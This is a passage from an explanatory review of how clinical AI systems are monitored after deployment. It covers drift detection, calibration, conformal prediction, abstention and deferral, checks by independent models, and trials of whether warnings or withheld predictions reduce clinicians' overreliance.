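Some changes are too small to notice in any one patient but can show up in an average. For example, a laboratory's new test kit might raise creatinine readings by 0.3 standard deviations. The average of 400 results normally varies by only about 0.05 standard deviations, so the rise is six times the usual variation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes statistical tests for such changes, which compare data from before and after a model enters use. If the software groups results by laboratory or scanner, the same tests can help staff find where a change began.

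Gradual drift is harder to detect, because this week's patients always look much like last week's. One method is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small deviations in the same direction. Each day, the software measures how far the average result is above its expected value, in units of its normal day-to-day variation. It subtracts an allowance, often 0.5, and adds the remainder to a running total that can't fall below zero. If the true average has risen by one unit, the total grows by about 0.5 a day and reaches an alarm level of 5 in about ten days. A second total can track falls in the same way.

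A batch comparison cannot identify which patients have received bad advice. Its alarms should therefore go to the people who maintain the software, which also spares clinicians another message. The maintainers can still get too many alarms. A hospital that tested 50 inputs every week, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each test, would typically get two or three false alarms a week. With enough patients, the tests will also detect differences too small to affect any prediction, so staff need to check whether a change in the inputs has made the model less accurate.

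### Unusual patients and wrong predictions

All of these methods test whether data are unfamiliar, but a clinician wants to know whether the advice is wrong. The two often differ. Challen and colleagues mention a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients that also worked in a community hospital, where patients were presumably less ill. A detector could correctly have flagged many of those patients as unfamiliar, but the flags would have done little to help find errors.

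Typical patients can also receive wrong predictions, because two people with almost identical records can have different diseases. Suppose a model makes predictions for 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are unusual, and is wrong for 20% of the unusual ones and 4% of the others. A perfect detector of unusual patients would flag all 50, which would catch 10 wrong predictions but miss the other 38, almost four-fifths of the total.

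The relation between the inputs and the outcome can change as well. A check on inputs can compare current patients' data with the training data, but it cannot reveal whether patients with the same data still have the same chance of the outcome. Some methods assume that they do. Amodei and colleagues object that nobody can test this assumption without knowing the outcomes, so a model that depends on it may fail without warning.

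Noori and colleagues studied a model that predicts missed appointments at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's area under the curve, only 0.65 on ordinary days, fell by up to 0.08. A patient's record may look the same on the day of a snowstorm as on any other day, so comparing it with the training data cannot reveal the problem unless the weather is one of the inputs.

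Slow changes in disease can have a similar effect. Challen and colleagues cite a study of models that predict acute kidney injury, in which false positives increased as the condition became less common. To detect this drift, a hospital has to compare predictions with what later happened to patients. Until those outcomes are known, the input checks give only an indirect warning.

Flags are usually followed by some form of human review, but Amodei and colleagues point out that this isn't always practical. The system may be unable to identify what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time to answer. A message that the lactate result is 22 hours old is easier to act on than a message that the patient's features are far from the training average. When several checks raise a flag, it would therefore make sense to show the clinician the most specific one.

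### Do some groups of patients get more flags?

Patients from groups that are rare in the training data are likely to receive more flags, even if the model predicts equally well for them. Suppose 90% of patients belong to a majority in which a test result averages 0, and 10% to a minority in which it averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A detector that measures each patient's distance from the overall average, with the usual 99% cut-off, would flag about 0.5% of the majority and 7% of the minority. Among 10,000 patients, 70 of the 117 flags would be for minority patients.

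Whether this is unfair depends on how accurate the model is for each group and what happens after a flag. If the model makes more mistakes in the minority group, the extra flags may direct attention to patients who need it. If it doesn't, the extra flags delay these patients' care for no benefit, and a system that withholds flagged predictions would deny them useful advice more often. Clinicians might also learn to dismiss warnings about these patients, including correct ones.

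Developers could instead measure each patient's distance from the average of their own group. In the example, this would flag about 1% of each group. But equal flag rates can also be misleading, because the model may need closer supervision in the group with less data. This method also requires identifying each patient's group, which is difficult when ethnicity records are incomplete or a patient belongs to several small groups.

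Direct evidence on this question is scarce. Gutbrod and colleagues, for instance, compared detectors across sets of images but did not compare them by patients' sex, age or ethnicity. Noori and colleagues compared groups of patients, but they measured how well the models predicted rather than how often a detector would have raised a flag.

BEACON's results suggest that a detector of unusual patients would rarely flag some groups for which the model predicts poorly. The model's area under the curve for circulatory failure was 0.81 in women and 0.87 in men. Women made up 64 of the 212 patients in the study, so the detector would be unlikely to flag them for their sex alone. For respiratory failure, the area under the curve was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or over, who made up more than half of the patients.

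A detector that considered the time and department together might have flagged many of the evening visits at Mount Sinai as unusual. These visits accounted for only 2,122 of more than 2.9 million predictions, and 42% of them were for women's health, compared with 6% at other times. The model predicted that patients would miss 32% of the evening visits, but they missed 59%.

Hospitals can look for groups that a detector overlooks by tracking the model's accuracy in each group over time, but small patient numbers make this difficult. Noori and colleagues used a CUSUM chart to follow the difference in BEACON's accuracy between men and women over 18-day periods. In early February 2026, the difference for circulatory failure briefly crossed the warning line. The researchers think this spike probably came from the small number of patients in each period. With 64 women over almost four months, a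 real decline in accuracy could have looked much the same at first.

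## How can a system recognise its own doubtful or surprising outputs?

Checking the inputs gives only indirect evidence of an error, so a system can also check its own output for two warning signs. One is uncertainty, as when a model gives pneumonia a probability of 45% and heart failure 40%. The other is conflict with another judgment, as when a model finds no bleeding on a scan where a radiologist sees some. Either sign can occur without the other, since a model can be nearly certain of a diagnosis that no doctor would make, or undecided between two that the doctor was already considering.

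### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a program assigns a 10% chance of error to each of 250 diagnoses, about 25 should be wrong. The table shows an invented program that diagnoses 1,000 patients and estimates how likely each diagnosis is to be wrong.

| Stated chance of error | Patients | Wrong diagnoses | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
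| 2% | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | 250 | 50 | 20% |
| 20% | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| 40% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The program is overconfident: its stated probabilities imply 105 errors, but it makes 165. This affects the earlier rule that a case is worth checking when its chance of error exceeds C/B, the burden of a check divided by the benefit of catching an error. If catching one error justifies eight checks, the threshold is 12.5%. The program would not flag the 250 patients with a stated risk of 10%, although checking them would catch 50 errors, enough to justify 400 checks.

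Developers can recalibrate the program by replacing each stated probability with the frequency they observed in past patients. For example, a stated 10% becomes 20% if the predicted outcome occurred in 20% of the patients given that figure. The correction may stop working when the patients or equipment change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites, a distribution shift required recalibrating the threshold.

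Even perfect calibration may not help a clinician decide which cases to check. A program that assigned a 16.5% chance of error to each of these patients' diagnoses would be well calibrated, since 165 of the 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, but would give no reason to check one patient before another. A useful program must also assign higher chances of error to the diagnoses that are more often wrong.

### Disagreement among copies of a model

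Developers can also train the same network many times from different random starting points and see whether the copies agree. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained 50 copies for each of four diagnostic tasks. They measured how evenly the votes were split with a quantity called entropy:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

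Here, p is the share of copies that diagnose the disease. Entropy is zero when all 50 agree and highest when they split 25 to 25.

The method worked fairly well for finding heart attacks in discharge summaries. A single network had an F1 score of 0.74 (F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and its maximum is 1). When the system withheld results for the 51% of patients on whom copies of the network disagreed most, its score for the rest rose to about 0.90.

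Entropy failed completely to identify doubtful diagnoses on chest X-rays. All 50 copies of the network gave the same diagnosis for every patient when checking for fluid around the lungs and collapsed lungs, so the entropy was always zero. Yet a single network's F1 score was only 0.84 for fluid and 0.63 for collapsed lungs. The copies had the same design and were trained on the same images, so they were likely to make the same mistakes.

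### Conformal prediction

Instead of one diagnosis with a probability, a system can give a set of diagnoses that contains the true one in, say, 90% of cases. Conformal prediction is a method for building such sets from any model's outputs. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual version, which has four steps:

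1. Set aside some patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not see in training. Suppose there are 99.
2. Give each of them a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of patients and α is the acceptable error rate. With 99 patients and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.80.
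4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis that would have a score of 0.80 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives a breathless patient probabilities of 85% for pneumonia, 10% for heart failure and 5% for a clot in the lung, the set contains only pneumonia. If the probabilities are 48%, 37% and 15%, the set contains both pneumonia and heart failure. The clinician can see from the larger set that the model has not narrowed the diagnosis to one, and which diagnoses remain.

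The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. So there is a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th lowest of the original scores, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

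The 90% is an average over patients, so it may not apply to any particular one. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are Black. The sets could contain the true diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of Black patients and still meet the 90% target overall. When they tested the method on images of seven skin conditions, it met its overall target only because it exceeded that target on ordinary moles. It fell short on all the other conditions, including melanoma.

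A set with only one diagnosis can also be misleading. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system choosing between "benign" and "malignant" could include the correct diagnosis for 90% of patients by giving both answers for those patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. A clinician who trusted the single answers would then be wrong every time. Real models usually do better on single answers, but the method does not guarantee it.

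The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples a hospital might have drawn, while a real hospital usually draws one and keeps using it. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested this on images of colon tissue with a target of 90%. When they calibrated with only 10 images, 19% of the calibration samples produced sets that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time. With 200 images, this problem disappeared.

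Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumor detector on tissue slides from three hospitals. On slides from two other hospitals, its prediction sets included the correct label less often than the target rate. The same happened when the researchers changed only the proportion of images that contained tumors. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee there.

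*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models of chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients but did so for only 22% to 25% in a second dataset. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, so most of their answers were confident but wrong. The paper recommends such sets partly because a drop like this immediately signals distribution shift, but a hospital can measure the drop only once it knows the true diagnoses.

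### Abstention and its price

Abstention means withholding a prediction and leaving the decision to the clinician. The simplest rule is to answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. The C/B rule can set this threshold, with C as the burden of handing over a case. If ten handovers are as bad as one error, the threshold is 90%.

The next table applies a series of stricter thresholds to the invented program from the calibration example.

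| Diagnoses withheld | Share of patients answered | Errors among the answers | Correct diagnoses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 165 of 1,000 (16.5%) | 0 |
| Stated chance of error 40% | 90% | 115 of 900 (12.8%) | 50 |
| Stated chance of error 20% or more | 75% | 70 of 750 (9.3%) | 155 |
| Stated chance of error 10% or more | 50% | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 355 |

Each step loses more correct diagnoses for every error it removes. The first removes 50 errors and loses 50 correct diagnoses, while the last removes another 50 errors but loses 200. The remaining 20 errors are among the program's most confident answers, and no threshold in the table can remove them without withholding every answer.

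Recalibration would help the hospital choose a point on this curve, since staff would know what error rate to expect. It would not improve the curve itself, because it changes the stated probabilities but not how patients rank.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real X-rays. They trained another network to decide when to abstain, using the probabilities from the 50 copies, which still differed when the votes were unanimous. For fluid around the lungs, the system was right 96% of the time when it answered for 64% of patients. Its accuracy rose to 99% when it answered for only 30% of patients, and to 99.7% when it answered for 18%.

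### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not account for how likely the clinician is to be right. Liu and colleagues' overall scores assumed that doctors would diagnose every deferred patient correctly, but a case that is hard for a model may also be hard for a doctor. Learning to defer also estimates the clinician's chance of being right. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), the best rule when all errors are equally bad is to hand over a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model.

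Suppose a system answers only when its model has at least a 90% chance of being right, and otherwise defers to a doctor. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a patient, and doctors are right about such patients 60% of the time, the system will defer even though the model is more likely to be right. If the model has a 92% chance and doctors are right 98% of the time, the system will answer when it should defer.

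To learn this deferral rule, the system needs examples of clinicians' decisions as well as the true diagnoses. One approach is to train the diagnostic model first, estimate the clinicians' accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong when a simple model cannot fit two groups of patients, one of which doctors diagnose perfectly. A model trained to do well on average may compromise and do badly on both groups. If developers train the model and the deferral rule together, the model can specialize in the group that doctors find hard.

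Doctors and models have different strengths in some tasks. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring of the liver, and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. A system that chose between them cut the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%.

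The possible gain from deferral depends on how often the person and the model are wrong about the same case. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) measured this with wildlife camera photographs in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. People were right about whether a photograph showed an animal 96.1% of the time, and a model was right 97.2% of the time. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 99.4% of the time, because both were wrong on the other 0.6% of photographs. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 0.1%.

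*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians handled deferred cases differently than they would have without the system. Deferral algorithms usually assume there is no such difference.

### Conflict with another judgment

When two judgments conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Suppose a doctor and a model choose between two diagnoses and make independent errors. If the doctor is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, they disagree on 26% of patients. The doctor is right in 18% of all cases and the model in 8%, so the model is right in less than a third of the disagreements. If the model is instead right 95% of the time, they disagree on about 14% of patients, and the model is right in about two-thirds of those cases. An alert telling the doctor that the model disagrees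 would therefore usually reflect a model error in the first case and a valuable correction in the second.

Software used in German mammography screening displayed an alert only if a radiologist had judged a mammogram unsuspicious and the software had rated it highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that this happened 2,233 times among 260,739 women. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer.

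About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. Some of these cancers might have been found without the alerts, because two radiologists read each mammogram. The share of correct alerts could also be higher than 9%, because some of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected might have had undetected cancers.

Disagreements in the other direction led to cancer diagnoses much less often. Of the mammograms the software tagged as normal, 8,032 still went to a conference of radiologists for further evaluation. The radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women for tests and found 20 cancers. That is about 2.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.4 per 1,000 in the whole group. Radiologists who used the software could see the "normal" tag, which may have made them less inclined to investigate.

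When a doctor and a model disagree on a diagnosis, that is a good reason to reconsider the case but not to adopt the model's answer, since there are usually more than two possible diagnoses and both may be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* compared experts' initial diagnoses with a language model's in 200 cases. The expert was wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where they disagreed, compared with 10 of the 158 where they agreed. But the experts were more accurate overall than the model working alone, so the model was probably wrong in many of those 28 cases too.

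A system can also compare an output with usual practice, for instance by calculating how often doctors have given similar patients such a high dose. This check would have flagged the order for 38.5 antibiotic tablets instead of one. But usual practice can be out of date, and the check would also flag correct advice to stop a drug that most doctors continue out of habit. It is most useful for differences that are very unlikely to be improvements, such as a dose many times higher than any on record.

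### Checking with an independent model

A hospital often cannot inspect or retrain a commercial product, but it can run other models on the same patient's data. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this for a commercial program that detects bleeding in the brain. They trained five models with different designs for the same task and compared their answers with the program's on 2,919 scans.

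| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the program | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If the system flagged every disagreement, it would catch 77% of the program's errors, and 35% of the flags would identify an error. This is much better than the result from the 50 unanimous copies in Liu and colleagues' X-ray tests, though the tasks were different. But the system would miss the other 138 errors, and 8.5% of the unflagged results would be wrong.

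The researchers set stricter criteria for a warning. If the program found no bleeding, they reduced confidence in the result only if all five models disagreed. They estimated the effect in groups with different rates of bleeding, assuming that radiologists would correct the flagged errors. Where 30% of patients had bleeding, the warnings improved accuracy by 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Where only 5% had bleeding, accuracy improved by just 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, because the program was already right about 98% of the patients it cleared. The warnings may therefore be worthwhile in an emergency department but a nuisance in an outpatient clinic.

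### Uncertainty in language models

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes three ways to estimate a language model's confidence in its answer. Developers can ask the model to state the probability that its answer is right. They can average the probabilities it assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote the answer. Or they can ask the same question several times and measure the share of responses that give the most common answer, so seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 70%.

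Counting identical answers works for multiple-choice questions, but two free-text answers can use different words for the same diagnosis. A method called semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such methods rely on the assumption that consistent answers are more likely to be correct.

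Evidence is mixed on how reliable language models' stated confidence is. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) reviews earlier studies. One found that language models tend to overstate their confidence and that no way of asking for it was consistently best. Another found that, for ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities on general questions. Those models are old, and results on general questions may not apply to medical ones.

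Agreement across answers has a more serious weakness. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each question in four sets of medical exam questions and examined the questions on which all eight agreed.

| Question set | Questions with unanimous answers | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
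| MedXpertQA, the hardest set | 29% | 79.0% |

All eight answers agreed less often on the hardest questions, but when they did, they were usually wrong. A system that displayed "high confidence" whenever all eight agreed would have misled its users on most of the MedXpertQA questions where it displayed that label. The rates depend on the model. With HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, only 6.2% of the unanimous MedQA answers were wrong.

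The other two measures, stated confidence and token probability, did not solve the problem. Token probability was better than stated confidence at identifying which unanimous answers were wrong, but across all the questions it performed at or below chance.

A language model from another company may still share the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 general multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Replacing a weak checker with a more accurate one may therefore catch more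 errors overall, but the errors that remain may be more alike across the two models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar pattern in language models that judge other models' answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, and it was higher among the most accurate models, including those from different companies.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) uses a simple formula to show how much correlated errors weaken a majority vote. If three judges make independent errors with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is about 6% when p is 15%. If their errors have correlation r, the majority's error rate rises from 6% towards 15% by a fraction r of the difference. It is 11.4% when r is 0.6, which the review considers a plausible worst case for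 models from the same family. With Hossain and colleagues' average of 0.21, it would be about 8%. These figures are illustrative because the review took its correlations from outside medicine.

A study of medical answer grading suggests that checks by other models are least effective against a model's most confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a model that graded answers from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria for a good reply. Three language models graded the same answers. On the first model's 92 errors, they repeated its mistake in 55.8% of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent. On its confident errors, they repeated the mistake in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. The sample is small, but a majority vote would have approved most of these confident errors.

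Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure, so *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) also measures "synchronized failure" when it evaluates votes among three models on radiology questions.

### When every check passes

A program could miss a very small bleed in a patient's brain and still pass all of these checks. The scan comes from a familiar machine and looks much like the training data. The program gives "no bleeding" a probability of 97%, which is well calibrated because 3 in 100 such patients do have a bleed, and this patient is one of them. The conformal set contains only "no bleeding", the probability is above the threshold for abstention, and five other models give the same answer. The radiologist may not see the bleed either. In Fang and colleagues' study, most of the 138 errors shared by all the models involved either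 extremely subtle bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding.

Adding a sixth model that reads the same scan is unlikely to help much, because the cause of the other five models' error is in the image. New information, such as a second scan some hours later or a report that the patient has become drowsy, is more likely to help.

*Unanimously Wrong* found something similar with language models. Telling a model to argue against its unanimous answers changed none of the 746 answers. When the researchers instead looked up evidence against each answer and included it with the question, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong cases and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones, depending on the question set. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but at least 73.5% of the wrong unanimous answers in each question set did not change.

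## Do warnings and withheld answers reduce overreliance?

A check that flags a doubtful answer helps a patient only if the clinician then acts differently. Qazi's group tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial released as a preprint in June 2026. In the group's first trial, errors in ChatGPT's recommendations had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. In the second, the group attached a warning to recommendations of the same kind.

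### A traffic light beside the advice

Seventy-two physicians trained in using language models diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to open recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two messages each time they opened one. The first message gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second rated that recommendation with a number and a red, orange or green light.

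The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. Under the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but less than 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, confidence scores of 70%, 80% and 90% would average 80% and produce a red light, while scores of 85%, 90% and 95% would average 90% and produce an orange one.

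Reviewers graded the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who saw the messages scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the harm in the first trial.

The doctors received the general notice, the number and the color together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The notice may have produced the whole benefit by making doctors more suspicious of every recommendation, or the light may have produced it. The difference matters to a hospital because a fixed notice costs almost nothing, while the light requires three more model runs for every recommendation. Separating their effects would require a trial with four groups: one with neither message, one with only the notice, one with only the light and one with both. A fifth group could see lights in random colors, to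 test whether doctors benefit from the information in the color or just from a reminder to look again.

The difference of 7.6 points also does not show what happened when the advice was right. The protocol's main hypothesis concerned the cases with flawed advice, but a warning can also put doctors off good advice. Suppose the messages raised scores by 15 points on the three flawed cases and changed nothing on the others. The average gain over all six would be 7.5 points. A gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would give the same average. In a hospital where only 5% of recommendations are wrong, the first pattern would raise the average score by 0.75 points and the second would lower it by 3.75. (A hospital might still accept the second pattern if the prevented errors were much more dangerous than the lost help.)

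The light may also have been more accurate in the trial than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers added errors to ChatGPT's recommendations instead of using mistakes it had made itself. The registration lists GPT-5.1 as one of the three raters, along with models from Anthropic and Google. GPT-5.1 may easily detect an error that someone has added to its own answer, but it is less likely to detect one that it made and would make again. The other two models may share some of those errors, as the tests of language models as judges suggest. A trial that used ChatGPT's real mistakes would show how often a wrong recommendation gets a green or orange light, and whether doctors then check it less than they would with no light.

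### Withholding the answer

A system can also withhold an answer instead of attaching a warning to it. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of whom practiced hospital medicine. The cases were based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition), and a patient can have several at once. For each patient, clinicians therefore decided separately whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

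Each clinician treated nine written cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's score for each of the three conditions, and 134 to see only the scores that a selection procedure had not withheld. In place of a withheld score, the screen showed "the model defers to you". Three of the six cases had at least one prediction that the procedure would withhold. The table covers only decisions about those predictions, and nearly all of the predictions were wrong.

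| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points, and withholding those predictions recovered 5. A simulation that made the usual assumption that clinicians decide withheld cases as they would alone would have predicted a recovery of all 12. The remaining difference, between 55% with predictions withheld and 62% for clinicians working alone, was not statistically significant. But Jabbour and colleagues had recruited enough clinicians to detect a drop of 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a real drop of 7.

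The whole benefit came from fewer unneeded treatments. When the model withheld its prediction, clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when it displayed a wrong one, and significantly more than when they worked alone (about 11 more for every 100 patients who needed a treatment). Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy could adopt abstention and make the potentially more harmful error more common.

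They suggest two reasons. Clinicians may take a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient does not have the condition. Before continuing, they had to select a statement that the model "may or may not believe" the patient had it, but someone can know this and still be influenced. The visible predictions may also draw attention away from the hidden one. If the screen gives heart failure a score of 85 and withholds the score for pneumonia, a doctor may order diuretics, think the breathlessness is explained and never consider antibiotics.

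The second reason fits the results slightly better. Clinicians rated the cases as a little harder when a prediction was missing, so they do not seem to have treated the message as reassurance. A general reluctance to treat should also have reduced unneeded treatments below the 40% rate seen without AI, but the rate was no lower. But this evidence is weak because the confidence interval for unneeded treatments ran from 19% to 68%. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference between those cases and later ones.

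If the visible predictions are the problem, the message could state which question is still open, for example by asking the clinician to decide from the X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia before ordering any treatment. Nobody in the study saw such a message. A system could also withhold all three predictions whenever its confidence in any one of them is low, but the clinician would then lose two that are probably right.

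### Who did worse when the model abstained?

The rise in missed treatments occurred mainly among clinicians who said they had never used a decision support tool in practice.

| Needed treatments missed | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used decision support (78 clinicians) | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Had not used it (181 clinicians) | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The experienced group's accuracy rose from 52% with wrong predictions to 61% with withheld ones, the same as without AI. The inexperienced group's accuracy rose only from 52% to 55%, compared with 64% without AI. These results do not establish that people learn to interpret withheld predictions. Jabbour and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance, because the study was too small for comparisons between subgroups. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely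 to be physicians and to be men.

The survey question was also ambiguous. It asked whether clinicians had "interacted with a clinical decision support tool", and 70% answered no. Most clinicians in US hospitals work with software that issues drug alerts, so many of those who answered no must have had a narrower kind of tool in mind. Respondents may also have differed in which tools they counted.

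The pattern was different when clinicians were grouped by length of training. Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 18 points, and withholding those predictions restored 13. Physicians lost 10 points and regained only 2. But with predictions withheld, both groups' rate of missing needed treatments was about 10 points higher than without AI. Withholding predictions may therefore be most helpful to the staff who are most affected by wrong advice, while leaving both groups prone to missing needed treatments.

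### A detector that knew the answers

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld every prediction they had classified as harmful, plus a few correct ones to make the task more realistic, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. This was a reasonable way to isolate how clinicians respond to abstention, but a system used in a hospital would not have the diagnoses in advance and would be worse at choosing which predictions to withhold.

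First, a real detector misses some wrong predictions, and clinicians still see those. If it caught 60% of the wrong predictions and clinicians responded as they did in the study, their accuracy on those decisions would be about 53%, recovering 3 of the 12 points lost. Accuracy could be even lower if clinicians checked the visible predictions less.

Second, a real detector withholds many more correct predictions. In the invented program from the previous section, even the mildest threshold withheld one correct diagnosis for every wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues' main results cover only the predictions their procedure selected, so they provide almost no evidence of how much clinicians lose when a system withholds good advice.

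### Why wildlife photographs gave a better result

Bondi and colleagues had earlier found that telling people a model had deferred made them more accurate. Their 198 participants, recruited online, looked for animals in 80 photographs from wildlife cameras. The researchers chose photographs on which the model had deferred, and its predictions were right for exactly half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions: no message, the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, or both the prediction and the notice. The two approximate figures in the table are calculated from the study's reported averages.

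| Participants' accuracy | No notice of deferral | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

The table also compares a warning on visible advice with a withheld answer, which neither of the two clinical studies does. Participants did better when they were told that the model had deferred but were not shown its prediction (61.9%) than when they were given the same notice along with the prediction (about 59%). Bondi and colleagues think the notice led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate on it.

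Displaying a prediction without the notice lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs the model had got wrong and raised it by 5.1 points on those it had got right. The gain was smaller partly because people already tended to agree with the model when it was right, which left less room for improvement. If these effects held at other levels of accuracy, showing predictions would improve overall accuracy when the model was right more than about 63% of the time. Outside the experiment, the model was right on 57.7% of the photographs it deferred and 97.8% of the rest, so it would make sense to hide its predictions for the deferred photographs and show the others.

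The two studies differ in ways that could explain their different results. Each photograph in Bondi and colleagues' study involved one question, so a deferral removed all the advice, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians still saw predictions about the patient's other possible conditions. Bondi and colleagues also compared a notice of deferral with no message from a model that participants knew about, not with working alone. Their main results are for overall accuracy, which can hide a rise in misses if false alarms fall. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better with the notice, but participants taking more care over a photograph is not good evidence of what a doctor will do on a ward round. Bondi and colleagues doubted that the pattern would hold for other tasks or levels of expertise.

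### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let clinicians judge advice by the reasons for it. Jabbour's group tested this in an earlier randomized study (*JAMA*, 2023), which also used written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw only a model's predictions, and others also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Predictions from deliberately biased models made clinicians less accurate, and the heatmaps did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

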